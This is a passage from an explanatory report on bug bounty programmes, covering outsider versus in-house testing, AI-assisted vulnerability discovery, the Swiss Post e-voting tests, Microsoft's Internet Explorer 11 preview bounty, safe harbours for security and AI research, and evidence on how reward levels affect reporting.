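Theory gives some reason to expect newcomers to find something. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, modelled what happens when testers run many tests on a large program and fix each bug they find. A bug that affects a share *E* of possible inputs survives *t* random tests with probability e^(−*Et*), which falls exponentially as testing continues. But a large program has many bugs, and testing soon removes those that affect many inputs while leaving those that affect very few.

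With these bugs combined, the chance that the next test fails falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant and *t* is the amount of testing. Ten times as much testing therefore makes failures only about ten times rarer. The same pattern had appeared in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

This result assumes that tests are spread over the whole program, which real tests rarely are. If a team runs all its tests on one tenth of a uniform program, that tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had run ten times as many tests across the whole program, but the other nine tenths don't improve. The team sees few failures and may believe the program is nearly finished. Brady and colleagues report that in their experience such a team soon reaches diminishing returns, and another tester who takes over often finds important bugs quite quickly.

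To see how much this can matter, suppose the payment app has 50 flaws in its permission checks and 50 in its timing, like the double refund. Each day, an in-house tester has a 10% chance of finding any given permission flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given timing flaw. For an outsider, these chances are reversed.

| Who searches | Permission flaws found | Timing flaws found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
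| In-house tester, 20 days | 44 | 9 | 53 |
| In-house tester, 40 days | 49 | 17 | 66 |
| In-house tester, 20 days, and outsider, 20 days | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The same tester would find 13 more flaws in another 20 days, while the outsider would find 37 more in that time. The outsider would also have found 53 flaws working alone, so the gain comes entirely from the difference in habits, not from greater skill. If the outsider had the same habits as the in-house tester, the two would find 66 flaws between them, the same number as one person working for 40 days.

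Brady and colleagues also recommend that testers work in parallel rather than one after another, because each then finds bugs more often. In the example, both people could finish within the same 20 days and still find 90 flaws between them. This would save the company 20 days, but the testers would report about 16 of the flaws twice.

Bounties attract many people, who can bring a wide range of testing habits. Finifter and colleagues found that recipients in both browser programmes had most commonly earned only one reward. According to a passage quoted in Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers*, Chrome had similar participation from first-time and repeat reporters. These findings are consistent with the idea that bounties bring in varied habits, but newcomers would add very little if they all ran the same free scanner.

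For *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 hackers and software testers to learn why their results differ. Both groups described similar steps for finding vulnerabilities. The study attributes the difference largely to experience, which had given the groups different knowledge of security, and therefore recommends better security training for testers.

On this account, a company could teach its own staff part of what gives outsiders their advantage. A tester who has worked on payment software for ten years may never have seen a timing attack, but can learn to look for one. The study is small, though, and relies on people's descriptions of their own work. It didn't compare what hackers and testers found when given the same program.

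### An experiment that could settle the question

The direct test is to have insiders and outsiders search the same build without sharing results. An unreleased build is best, because no customer is at risk while a flaw waits to be fixed. The payment company could freeze a build for 30 days and give it to its own testers and a group of invited hunters. Reviewers who don't know which group sent each report would then check the reports and match duplicates. The company would learn how many of the flaws found by hunters were also found by its testers within the 30 days.

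Even this design could mislead. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* points out that slow tools made flaws seem rare, when a product might have 6 or 6,000. (HackerOne sells bounty services, but this argument holds regardless.) If a product has 6,000 flaws and two equally skilled teams each find 60 at random, they will have fewer than one in common on average, so chance alone will make each team miss nearly everything the other found.

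The company therefore needs a second team of its own staff, with the same budget as the hunters. Suppose this team finds 18 flaws that the first in-house team missed, while the hunters find 28. Hiring the hunters then uncovered 10 more flaws than paying for more in-house work. If the two figures were equal, the hunters would have added more searching but not a different kind. The company should repeat the test on several builds, because a few lucky people can decide a single round. It should also keep monitoring the product after release, since attackers may find flaws that all three teams missed.

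An experiment like this is awkward to run on a released product, because customers would be left exposed while the people who could fix a serious flaw weren't told about it, to see whether they would notice it themselves.

### When both sides use the same AI models

AI has changed how outsiders work as well as how companies test. Wordfence, which makes security software for WordPress sites, tracks AI use among the people who report vulnerabilities to it. Its paper *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) shows that the share of reports whose finders had used AI rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking to about 66% by the spring. The number of reports had grown by 453% since October 2025. Researchers reported their own AI use, but they had no financial reason to lie, because Wordfence pays the same either way.

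Outsiders with a good AI system can find many flaws that a project's own developers have missed. OpenSSL announced twelve previously unknown flaws on 27 January 2026, and an outside company, AISLE, had found all of them with its AI system. In an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, AISLE says its system found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received official catalogue numbers for 2025. These results don't show how much of AISLE's success came from being an outsider and how much came from having a better tool, because OpenSSL's developers might have found the same flaws if they had run the same system.

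Outsiders reported only about 10% of the Firefox security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026, when Mozilla was also using AI to search for flaws itself. Finifter and colleagues had attributed 24% to the bounty a decade earlier, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The outsiders' share fell because insiders were finding so many more bugs. There is no sign that outsiders had run out of flaws to report, and the bugs they reported still outnumbered all those that Mozilla had fixed in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla also said that it had seen no bug from its AI search that an elite human researcher could not have found.

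The earlier example suggests why shared tools might narrow the gap. Suppose both testers now use a model that gives them a 10% chance per day of finding each of the 100 flaws, whether in permissions or timing. The in-house tester finds about 88 in 20 days, and the outsider adds only about 11 more in 20 days, compared with 37 before. If the app also has ten flaws of a kind that the model never detects, both testers will miss all ten, and their close agreement may give the company false confidence.

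Two people with similar models may search very differently. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an undisclosed flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous AI tool ran for almost 12 hours and processed 60 million tokens (small pieces of text) without finding the flaw. Leading models found it inconsistently. A model running on a local machine found it every time, because the simple program controlling it went through the code file by file.

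This was a single flaw, so it is weak evidence about which tool is best in general. It does show that how someone directs a model can matter more than how strong the model is. The inconsistent results also mean that a second run may find something the first one missed, even with the same model. A company could therefore get some of what outsiders add by paying for repeated in-house searches and varying how it directs them.

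The gap will probably narrow most for flaws that a model can find in source code and confirm by crashing the program, especially in open-source software, where insiders and outsiders can read the same files. It will likely stay wider for flaws that depend on using the product in an unusual way or on combining several weaknesses. For closed software, insiders can give their models the source code while most outsiders cannot, so better models could even increase the insiders' lead. An experiment like the one above could test this by giving every team the same model and computing budget and letting each decide how to use them.

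## Opening an unreleased system to paid testers

Outside testers add the most when they search places the staff have not searched, or use methods the staff have not tried. The developer's terms largely determine whether they can do this, because a tester who can reach only the login page will mostly report flaws there.

### When to open, and which build to expose

A developer should open a bounty only after its own tests have stopped turning up easy flaws. Otherwise it will pay outsiders for flaws a scanner could have found. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounties and advised the Pentagon on its bounty program, argues in *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (Wittes, Moussouris and Patja, 2024) that a company should prevent and find as many flaws as it can, and use a bounty for those it misses. She complains that very small companies now run bounties instead of doing their own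 security work.

The latest sensible date to open the bounty depends on how long repairs take. Suppose testing lasts three weeks, and the payment company's engineers then need a week to check the last reports and three weeks to fix and retest a serious flaw. The bounty then has to open at least seven weeks before launch.

The company can soon tell from the testers' reports whether it opened the app at the wrong time. If it opened too early, most of the reports will describe flaws its staff had already listed or features its programmers have since rewritten. If it opened too late, a report of a serious flaw will force it to choose between postponing the launch and releasing the app with a known vulnerability.

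The test build should match the planned release as closely as possible but hold only invented data. Swiss Post, the national postal service, did this for a public test of its online voting system in 2019. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), the test system matched the planned production system except that Swiss Post switched off a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses, because it would have locked testers out.

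When a test site differs from the product, testers report flaws in the test site itself. Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme* describes a later bounty in which the company accepted seven minor findings about its servers and code. Five of them concerned the test platform or its landing page, including an error page that revealed when it was created, so fixing them did little to make an election more secure.

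### Microsoft's bounty on the Internet Explorer 11 preview

Before 2013, Microsoft paid nothing for individual flaws. Moussouris recalls that the company already received at least 250,000 emails a year about possible security problems, so it feared that offering cash might bring in even more. But many of the useful reports came too late, because researchers who found flaws in a preview of Internet Explorer held them until the final version was out.

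Microsoft attributed this to money. Brokers such as HP's Zero Day Initiative bought flaws for defensive use, but Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013) explains that many brokers did not buy flaws in beta software. A researcher who found a flaw in the preview could therefore earn money by waiting until release to sell it. Moussouris told eWeek that three years earlier, more than 90% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed had come directly from researchers, but that this was no longer true.

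In the 2024 interview she gave a different reason. Researchers who reported flaws for free wanted to be credited by name in a Microsoft security bulletin, and Microsoft did not issue bulletins for flaws that affected only a beta.

Microsoft offered up to $11,000 per flaw in the Internet Explorer 11 preview during its first 30 days, from 26 June to 26 July 2013. Microsoft's *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013) describes the plan as offering attractive rewards when there were few buyers, if any. The company did not try to outbid other buyers. In the first two weeks of this bounty and two others launched with it, Microsoft received more vulnerability reports than in an average month, some from people who had rarely or never reported to it directly.

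Several flaws had qualified for payment by the end of the 30 days. The Hacker News (2013) put the total at 15 flaws from six researchers, for a little over $28,000. By contrast, Microsoft's *Bounty News Update* (2013) reported that the company had received no report serious enough for a bulletin in the first 30 days of the Internet Explorer 10 beta.

This is good evidence that payment led people to report flaws earlier, though it compares only two previews. The standards also differed, because the bounty paid for some lesser flaws, such as leaks of memory addresses, that might not have earned a bulletin by themselves. Microsoft also promised to name the finders publicly, so the effect of money can't be separated from the effect of credit. Crediting people who find preview flaws costs almost nothing, and a developer could try that alone before offering cash.

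Microsoft might eventually have heard about all of these flaws without the bounty. Moussouris says it led people who were going to report anyway to do so much earlier in the release cycle. That was still worth paying for, since the company could repair the browser before most customers had it. The weakness was the 30-day limit, after which researchers who found a flaw again had reason to keep quiet until the final release. A developer with a long preview should therefore keep some reward or credit in place until the preview ends.

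### Public or invited testers

A public bounty brings in people the developer would not have thought to ask, and it is more convincing to critics because the developer has not picked the examiners. However, the developer has to deal with a large and unpredictable number of reports. The number of people who sign up is a poor measure of how much testing takes place. In the 2019 Swiss test, 3,186 people registered, 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 collected the voting cards needed to cast a test vote, and 80 sent in a report.

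A developer that invites its testers can check who they are, give them more access, and stop inviting people when its staff fall behind. Swiss Post learned the value of a slow start when it first tried a bounty programme and a budget meant for six weeks ran out in just under four hours, as Nafzger recounts in *Why Swiss Post needs a bug bounty programme*. A developer that doesn't know how many reports to expect might invite twenty people, clear their reports, and then invite fifty more.

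The developer may invite testers who lack the right skills. Swiss Post's private programme invited more than 1,500 bounty hunters over nine months and received 39 reports. Only two described serious flaws, both in the cryptography. One came from Thomas Haines, an academic who had already studied the 2019 system, and the other from three researchers at a French laboratory. Swiss Post paid €47,500 of its €49,450 in bounties for those two reports. A developer should therefore work out which skills its threat model requires and look for people who have them. For the payment app, two specialists in timing attacks might be more useful than another hundred general web testers.

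Developers can also combine public and private testing. In July 2026, Swiss Post ran a public test of its voting system and gave 20 selected testers extra options for examining it (Dauner, 2026, *Hacker test passed*). It received 85 reports and confirmed six. The most serious could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten the votes. Swiss Post did not publish separate results for the two groups, so it is unclear whether the extra options helped.

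A developer has good reason to exclude its own programmers from paid testing, since they could plant a flaw and have a friend report it. But excluding people because they work for another organization is usually a mistake. Ivan Fratric, the first person to earn Microsoft's preview bounty, worked at Google. Swiss Post gave access to its voting code only to individuals acting on their own responsibility and not as employees. Read literally, that rule shut out a university cryptographer who wanted to study the code as part of the job.

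### What testers should be able to see and use

Source code lets testers find flaws they could never reach from outside, and saves them days of guesswork about how the product works. Developers worry that the code will leak to competitors or attackers. Giving it only to invited testers reduces that risk but also means fewer people examine the code. If nearly all reports concern web settings and none concern what happens on the server, the testers probably had too little access.

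Each tester also needs at least two test accounts. To prove the flaw in the payment app's account statements, a tester signs in with one account and requests the other's statement. With only one account, the tester would have to request a stranger's statement, which on a live system means reading a real person's finances.

A developer that charges for use of its product should give testers free usage credits. If testers have to pay for every failed attempt, many will stop early or never start. This matters particularly for AI models, since an automated search for a jailbreak can use thousands of requests.

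Giving testers generous access makes their findings harder to rank, as it does in private tests. The developer can ask testers to state in each report which special access they used, then consider this when deciding what to repair first.

### Writing a scope that says what counts as a win

A good scope specifies the results testers should try to achieve and lets them choose the method. In 2019, Swiss Post's rewards showed testers which results the organisers feared most. It offered the most for changing votes without voters or auditors noticing, and less for changes that auditors would detect. It offered smaller rewards for breaking ballot secrecy and for destroying votes, according to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*.

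The scope must also state what proof the developer will accept. Microsoft's *New bounty program details* (2013) lists the proof required for each type of flaw in the browser. Every report needed a proof of concept, meaning a file or web page that triggers the flaw. Higher rewards required a working attack that ran the attacker's own code on the computer, and the highest also required a written explanation of the technique. Microsoft wanted complete attacks so that it could study the methods and build defences against all flaws of the same kind.

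Complete attacks are reasonable for a browser, which researchers can attack on their own computers, but a complete attack on an online service could expose other people's data. *Statement of Katie Moussouris* (Moussouris, 2018) summarises the US Justice Department's advice that such services encourage the use of test accounts, allow only the minimum proof that a flaw exists, and tell testers how to store, send and destroy any private data they come across.

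The payment company's scope might include these three results:

| Result that earns a reward | Proof required | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Play money leaves an account without its owner's approval | The requests in order, with both balances before and after | Use only the two accounts supplied |
| One customer can read another's data | One record from the tester's second account | Stop after the first record |
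| An outsider gains a staff member's powers | A screenshot of the staff page | Do not call or write to staff |

Organisers should have a reason for each attack they exclude from a test. The Swiss organisers ruled out flooding the servers with traffic, tricking people with fake messages, and attacking the cantons, the printers or voters' own computers. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* argues that flooding would disrupt the test and teach the organisers nothing new, and that a public test could not realistically simulate the mistakes of deceived people. The organisers also admitted that some of the forbidden attacks posed a relevant risk. An exclusion is therefore safe only if someone tests the excluded part in another way. The payment company bans calls to its support desk in the bounty, so it should hire a red team to make those calls.

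A scope is probably too narrow if staff have to reject serious reports under its rules. It is too vague if testers and staff keep arguing about whether a result qualifies. Even a well-written scope will miss something, so the developer should provide an address for out-of-scope reports and promise to read them.

### The Swiss Post test of 2019

Swiss cantons had been trialling electronic voting since 2004. Swiss Post's new system, built by the Spanish company Scytl, added what Swiss law calls complete verifiability. Each voter receives a sheet of secret codes by post and checks that the website returns the right code, which confirms that the system recorded the vote as intended. The authorities can then check mathematically that nobody changed votes before the count.

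Swiss law first required an accredited body to validate the system privately and certify it, a process that included an intrusion test. Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* calls the published code certified, but *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes that version as still awaiting certification for use by the whole electorate. Swiss Post stated in its terms for access to the code that the system had passed its tests under the federal ordinance.

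Swiss Post published the code of its e-voting system on 7 February 2019, and the public test ran from 25 February to 24 March. The federal government and cantons contributed 250,000 Swiss francs to the test. Testers submitted 173 reports. SCRT, the security firm that ran the test for the authorities, confirmed 16, all minor departures from good practice, and the testers earned 2,000 francs in total. Nobody broke into the system, changed a vote or learned how anyone had voted.

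Researchers who read the code found a much more serious flaw. Before the count, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can link them to voters, and each server produces a mathematical proof that it changed none of the votes. Haines and colleagues showed that the system did not verify how certain numbers used in the proof had been chosen. Someone who controlled a server and knew how those numbers were made could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed.

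A second flaw was in the proof that a voter's computer sends with each vote to show that the encrypted vote matches the codes the voter will see. The computer commits to a claim, the system calculates an unpredictable question from that claim, and only an honest computer should be able to answer it. But the software left part of the claim out of the calculation, so a malicious program could work out the question first and then choose the missing part to fit its answer. It could submit a meaningless vote while the voter received all the right codes.

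Swiss Post confirmed the flaws but played down the danger. It pointed out that an attacker would need control of its secured servers and help from several insiders to exploit the faulty shuffle. That is true, but it is a poor defence of a system that was supposed to reveal cheating as long as one server-side component stayed honest. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) argues that officials would notice the meaningless votes when decrypting the ballot box. They would, but the affected voters would still have lost their votes.

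The authorities counted three serious flaws in all. One also affected the older system that four cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that system from the vote of 19 May.

The private checks had detected at least one of the problems. Swiss Post disclosed that someone had identified the shuffle flaw in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. In that case, the failure was in retesting the repair.

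The public test had little chance of finding these flaws. SCRT acknowledges in The Daily Swig's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* that testers could do very little against votes on the server because they had no direct access to the back end. The researchers had demonstrated the flaws from the code, not by attacking the test system, so their reports fell outside the test's scope. By the end of the test, Swiss Post had received 84 separate reports about the source code, which contained all three critical findings.

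The public test may have contributed to the findings in the code, since the Chancellery suspects that publicity about the test drew more people to the code. But the test's clean result showed only that strangers did not break in through the public website in four weeks. The Chancellery concluded that future programmes should consider rewarding findings in code and documents, and Swiss Post's next bounty rewarded both.

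### Non-disclosure agreements and the right to publish

The researchers who found the flaws never accepted Swiss Post's terms for reading the code. The *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement* required researchers to report every flaw confidentially and to wait until 45 days after their last message with the owners about a flaw before publishing it, a period the owners could extend. It also prohibited any action intended to harm the owners' reputation.

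Someone who reported a flaw on the first day, 7 February, could not normally have published it before 24 March, the last day of the public test. Each further message would have restarted the waiting period. But the federal ordinance gave anyone the right to examine the code and publish studies of it. Critics argued that the terms broke the ordinance, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery told Swiss Post to review them.

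The researchers used one of the copies of the code circulating online. *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, from Open Privacy, the organisation of one of the researchers, Sarah Jamie Lewis, states that this let them publish without the risk of being silenced. They still contacted Swiss Post and the Chancellery, agreed when each side would announce the flaws, and published the first on 12 March, while the test was still running. Swiss Post later paid them a reward anyway. Open Privacy's share was 2,500 francs, more than all the participants in the official test had earned together.

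Critics object that companies can use bounties to buy silence, since a finder who needs the money will accept whatever secrecy comes with it. In the best-known abuse, Uber paid $100,000 through its bounty programme in 2016 to two people who had taken data on 57 million users and drivers, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. At a Senate hearing on the case, Moussouris distinguished paying for a bug from paying for a breach. She added that defensive buyers do not traditionally require finders to stay silent once the flaw is fixed.

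Developers reply that early publication helps attackers. This argument is strong for software in use and weaker for an unreleased product, which has no customers to expose. However, new products often share parts with old ones. One of the Swiss weaknesses was also in a system used for a state election in New South Wales, where officials had to install an emergency patch during voting. Publishing too soon could have endangered that election, as could an agreement that stopped the researchers from warning Australia.

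The developers' argument therefore justifies a delay with a definite end, but not permanent silence. The delay should run from the first report, so that a developer can't prolong it by sending another email. The finder should be free to publish once the repair is out or the delay expires, and to warn other affected organisations in private before then. A developer that also wants to keep unannounced features secret until launch can use a separate clause that ends on launch day and doesn't restrict what testers may publish about flaws afterwards.

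Swiss Post now publishes its technical documents openly. Its *Information on the Code of Conduct* commits the company to respecting researchers' academic freedom and asks researchers to coordinate disclosure.

### Permission to test

A safe harbour is a system owner's promise to treat testing within its rules as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Testers particularly need one in Switzerland, where getting around security measures is an offence. Christian Folini, a security consultant, said in The Daily Swig's *Swiss Post releases bug bounty safe harbor wording under Creative Commons license* that without one, testers can go no further than a port scan, which only checks which services a computer offers. Swiss Post wrote a safe-harbour clause for the 2019 test and later let other organisations copy it.

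In the United States, the main legal risk for testers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that law over good-faith security research, but the policy does not stop a company from suing.

A developer also can't give permission on behalf of others. The payment company can waive its own claims, but its partner bank and the firm that hosts its servers could still complain. The company should get their written consent before testing opens or clearly exclude their systems. It should also decide what happens to a tester who breaks a rule by accident, for example by opening a real customer's record. If one such mistake cancels all protection, careful people may stay away or hide the mistake instead of reporting it.

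### Safe harbours and disclosure for AI systems

AI developers' terms of use generally forbid what a tester needs to do, such as trying to get a model to give dangerous instructions. The company can close the tester's account without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore asked developers to commit not to take legal action over good-faith research or suspend researchers' accounts for it.

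*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting in software security. It proposes a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers can reproduce and sort the reports they receive. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, and that shared arrangements be set up to pass each report to everyone it affects.

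There is a strong case for sharing jailbreak reports among developers, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a tester reports it to only one developer under a non-disclosure agreement, the others remain exposed without knowing it. However, each additional recipient of a working jailbreak could leak it. A broad scope also brings in complaints about bias or bad advice, which are harder to confirm than a crash. These are proposals, and developers would have to try them to learn whether the benefits outweigh the extra work.

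In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording that companies can adopt, the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to sue over it, and sets aside terms of use that would otherwise forbid it. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a tester who finds a jailbreak under one company's safe harbour can't assume permission to try it on a competitor's model. AI developers' own bounties set further conditions, some of them stricter on confidentiality.

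### Terms to settle before opening

Before the first tester gets access, the developer should have put the following in writing:

- The opening and closing dates, and the time reserved for repairs before release.
- The exact build under test, how it differs from the planned release, and how testers will learn of changes to it.
- Who may take part, who may be paid, and whether people may test as part of their job.
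- What each tester receives, including source code, at least two accounts and enough free use to finish the work.
- The results that earn a reward, and the proof required for each.
- The attacks and systems that are off limits, the reason for each exclusion, and who will test those parts instead.
- The point at which a tester must stop, and how to store, send and delete any private data.
- Where to send a serious flaw that falls outside the scope, and whether it can still earn a reward.
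- Who checks reports, how soon they will answer, and how a tester can challenge a decision.
- The legal protection on offer, its treatment of honest mistakes, and the consent of any outside company whose systems are involved.
- For AI systems, protection against account suspension, and the terms of use that do not apply to testers.
- The date after which a finder may publish, whether or not the developer has fixed the flaw.
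- Whom a finder may warn before that date, and how the developer will credit the finder.

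## Setting the reward

Good terms let testers do useful work, but testers also need a reason to start. A tester who could spend the month on another company's bounty will compare what each search is likely to pay. A developer has to make the same calculation to set a sensible reward.

### What a tester can expect to earn

A bounty normally pays only the first person to report a valid flaw. The tester's expected pay is therefore:

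*chance of finding a valid flaw × chance of reporting it first × reward − cost of the time spent*

The cost of time is whatever the tester could have earned elsewhere in the same hours, plus any spending on tools and computing.

Suppose a tester suspects that the payment app can be made to refund a payment twice. Checking would take 40 hours, which the tester values at $50 each, and has a 20% chance of confirming the flaw. The search costs $2,000, so if nobody else is looking, the reward must be at least $10,000 for the tester to break even. A reward of $3,000 would attract only testers who work much faster or have much better odds. It would also be enough for a customer who stumbled on the flaw and needs an hour to write it up.

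Rewards for hard targets have to rise faster than the hours needed to test them. If a better-defended part of the app takes twice as long to test and the tester is half as likely to find a flaw, the break-even reward is four times as high. A developer that pays the same for every flaw will mostly hear about easy ones. For some targets, the break-even reward may exceed the harm the flaw could do. The developer should then leave that flaw out of its calculations or pay a specialist by the hour, which moves the risk of finding nothing from the tester to the developer.

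Duplicates reduce expected pay further. In the table below, each tester has the same 20% chance of finding the double refund, and everyone who finds it is equally likely to be first.

| Testers searching | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Chance that a given tester earns the reward | Reward at which testers break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | $10,000 |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | $14,900 |
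| 10 | 89% | 9% | $22,400 |
| 20 | 99% | 5% | $40,500 |

Going from ten testers to twenty raises the chance of discovery by only ten percentage points, but the company must raise the reward by 81% to keep them all searching. It doesn't pay for duplicate reports directly, but it still bears their cost through the reward. With ten testers who just break even, its average payment is $20,000, which equals the value of all ten testers' time, including those who earn nothing.

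A developer can reduce this waste by giving invited testers different parts of the product, or by publishing a list of known flaws. It could also pay a small sum for duplicates that arrive within a few days of the first report. These payments lower the risk that testers in a crowded programme work for nothing, but they also give friends a reason to share a finding and report it twice.

The model leaves out credit, curiosity and the hope of a job, which attract people the money alone would not. It also assumes that testers are indifferent to risk, but someone who pays the rent from bounties may prefer a guaranteed $2,000 contract to a one-in-five chance of $10,000.

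### Google's increase of July 2024

The best evidence on how testers respond to money comes from Google's main bounty programme, which covers its websites and online services. In July 2024, after hardly changing its rewards since 2013, Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. It also raised many others, such as the top reward for running code in another person's browser, which went from $7,500 to $20,000. Rewards for the least important systems stayed almost the same.

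Wang and colleagues analysed 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted only distinct flaws that Google's reviewers had classed as vulnerabilities, and left out bugs from special events and grants. Google Cloud split off into its own programme in October 2024, with similar rewards, and they included it so that the data covered the same software throughout. For comparison, they used another 367 bugs from 199 researchers, reported to Google's programmes for abuse of its services and for open-source software, whose rewards had stayed similar since 2022.

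A simple comparison of averages can mislead if reports were already rising. The researchers therefore fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onward:

*Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε*

Here *Y* is the number of bugs in a month, *T* is the number of months since July 2024 (negative for earlier months), *D* is 0 before the reward increase and 1 afterwards, and *ε* is noise. *β₁* is the jump in July, and *β₂* is the change in slope, which matters because a hard bug may take months to find. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect of the reward increase only if the bug count would have continued smoothly without the higher reward.

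Total bugs rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month. But the estimated jump in July was 10 bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so the jump could easily have been chance.

The results were clearer for the most valuable bugs. Tier 0 bugs, which affect one of Google's most sensitive systems or could have global impact, rose by 3.0 a month, and the estimated jump of 2.3 was statistically significant. Reports that Google's reviewers marked "high merit" for exceptional quality rose by 3.2 a month, and their jump narrowly missed statistical significance. Bugs of high or critical severity rose by 5.5 a month without a clear jump. None of these types rose significantly in the comparison programmes.

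The researchers then calculated elasticities by dividing the percentage change in bugs by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs.

| Bugs | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 → 48.33 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
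| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0, the elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The estimate is uncertain because Google had received very few of these bugs. The published shares imply about one every three months before the increase, so a few reports change the percentage greatly. The figure of 7 is too uncertain to plan a budget on, but even the bottom of the interval indicates a strong response.

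The high-merit interval is harder to use because it is so wide. Doubling the reward would bring only about a third more bugs at the low end, 0.36, and more than five times as many again at the high end, 5.39. The data show that high-merit reports increased a great deal, but not how many more another reward increase would bring.

### Who found the extra bugs

Some of the extra high-value bugs came from people who were already taking part. These veterans found a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after the increase than before it. Tier 2, which contains the lowest-paying of Google's own mainstream applications, accounted for a much smaller share of all bugs. This suggests that veterans moved to better-paid targets.

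The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None had transferred from Google's other programmes. They may have come from other companies' bounties, or the higher pay may have persuaded them to work harder.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing researchers into professionals and incidental finders. Professionals choose where to search, so higher pay can change their choice. Incidental finders come across a bug while using a Google product and only need enough money to make reporting it worthwhile. Because they have already found the flaw, raising the reward from $3,000 to $9,000 doesn't produce more of them. Most participants are incidental finders, which would explain why a large increase brought better reports without attracting many new people.

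### How far to trust the result

Wang and colleagues warn against reading the elasticities as proof of cause and effect. They knew of no major reward changes at the main competing programmes, but couldn't check every programme or what brokers who buy attacks were offering. The number of flaws to find may also have changed as Google altered its software.

Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* records a major revision of Google's rewards for the Chrome browser on 28 August 2024. TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000* reports that the revision raised the maximum to $250,000. The revision could have drawn researchers away from the programme in the study, which would make the measured effect too small. The publicity could equally have brought more people to Google's bounties in general.

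The average reward is also an imperfect measure of price. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the posted rewards had not changed, presumably because people reported a different mix of bugs. The elasticities for the main programme therefore combine the effects of higher prices and better bugs. The old public reward table also had no category called Tier 0, so some of the increase could have come from reviewers classifying borderline bugs more generously once it existed.

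The launch of the separate Cloud programme may also explain part of the rise. With all Cloud bugs removed, total reports no longer increased, but Tier 0 and high-merit reports still did. This check excluded about 40% of the programme's earlier bugs, and a large grant in December 2024 had drawn some of the best researchers away from non-Cloud work.

Reports of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. By then, AI tools, new AI products and higher rewards elsewhere had made it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of Google's reward increase.

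### What each extra bug cost

Google pays the new price for every bug, including those that researchers would have reported at the old one. Each extra bug therefore costs more than the reward its finder receives. Google's monthly bill for high-merit bugs rose from about $7,600 to $60,800, for 3.17 more bugs:

*(4.67 × $13,017 − 1.50 × $5,064) ÷ 3.17 ≈ $16,800*

Of that, $13,017 is the average new reward. The other $3,800 or so is the total increase in rewards for the 1.5 bugs a month that were already coming in, divided by the number of extra bugs.

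The gap between the cost of an extra bug and the average reward is wider where testers respond less to higher rewards. By the same calculation, each extra bug of high or critical severity cost about $17,100, more than twice the new average reward of $7,558. Each extra bug of any kind cost about $11,500, nearly three times the average of $4,175. For a small increase in the reward, one more bug costs the reward multiplied by *1 + 1/elasticity*. That is twice the reward at an elasticity of 1 and five times the reward at 0.25.

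These figures assume that the higher rewards caused the whole increase. If half of the additional high-merit bugs would have arrived anyway, each additional bug the rewards brought in cost about $28,500. None of the figures include the wages of staff who check the reports.

Even $28,500 could be a bargain for a flaw that exposes millions of accounts. Whether the payment company should spend that much depends on what the flaw could cost its customers and what its own testers could find for the same money. The company should at least avoid raising every reward at once, because it will spend less per extra bug if it raises rewards only for the results it most fears, as Google largely did.

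### Why testers leave for newer programmes

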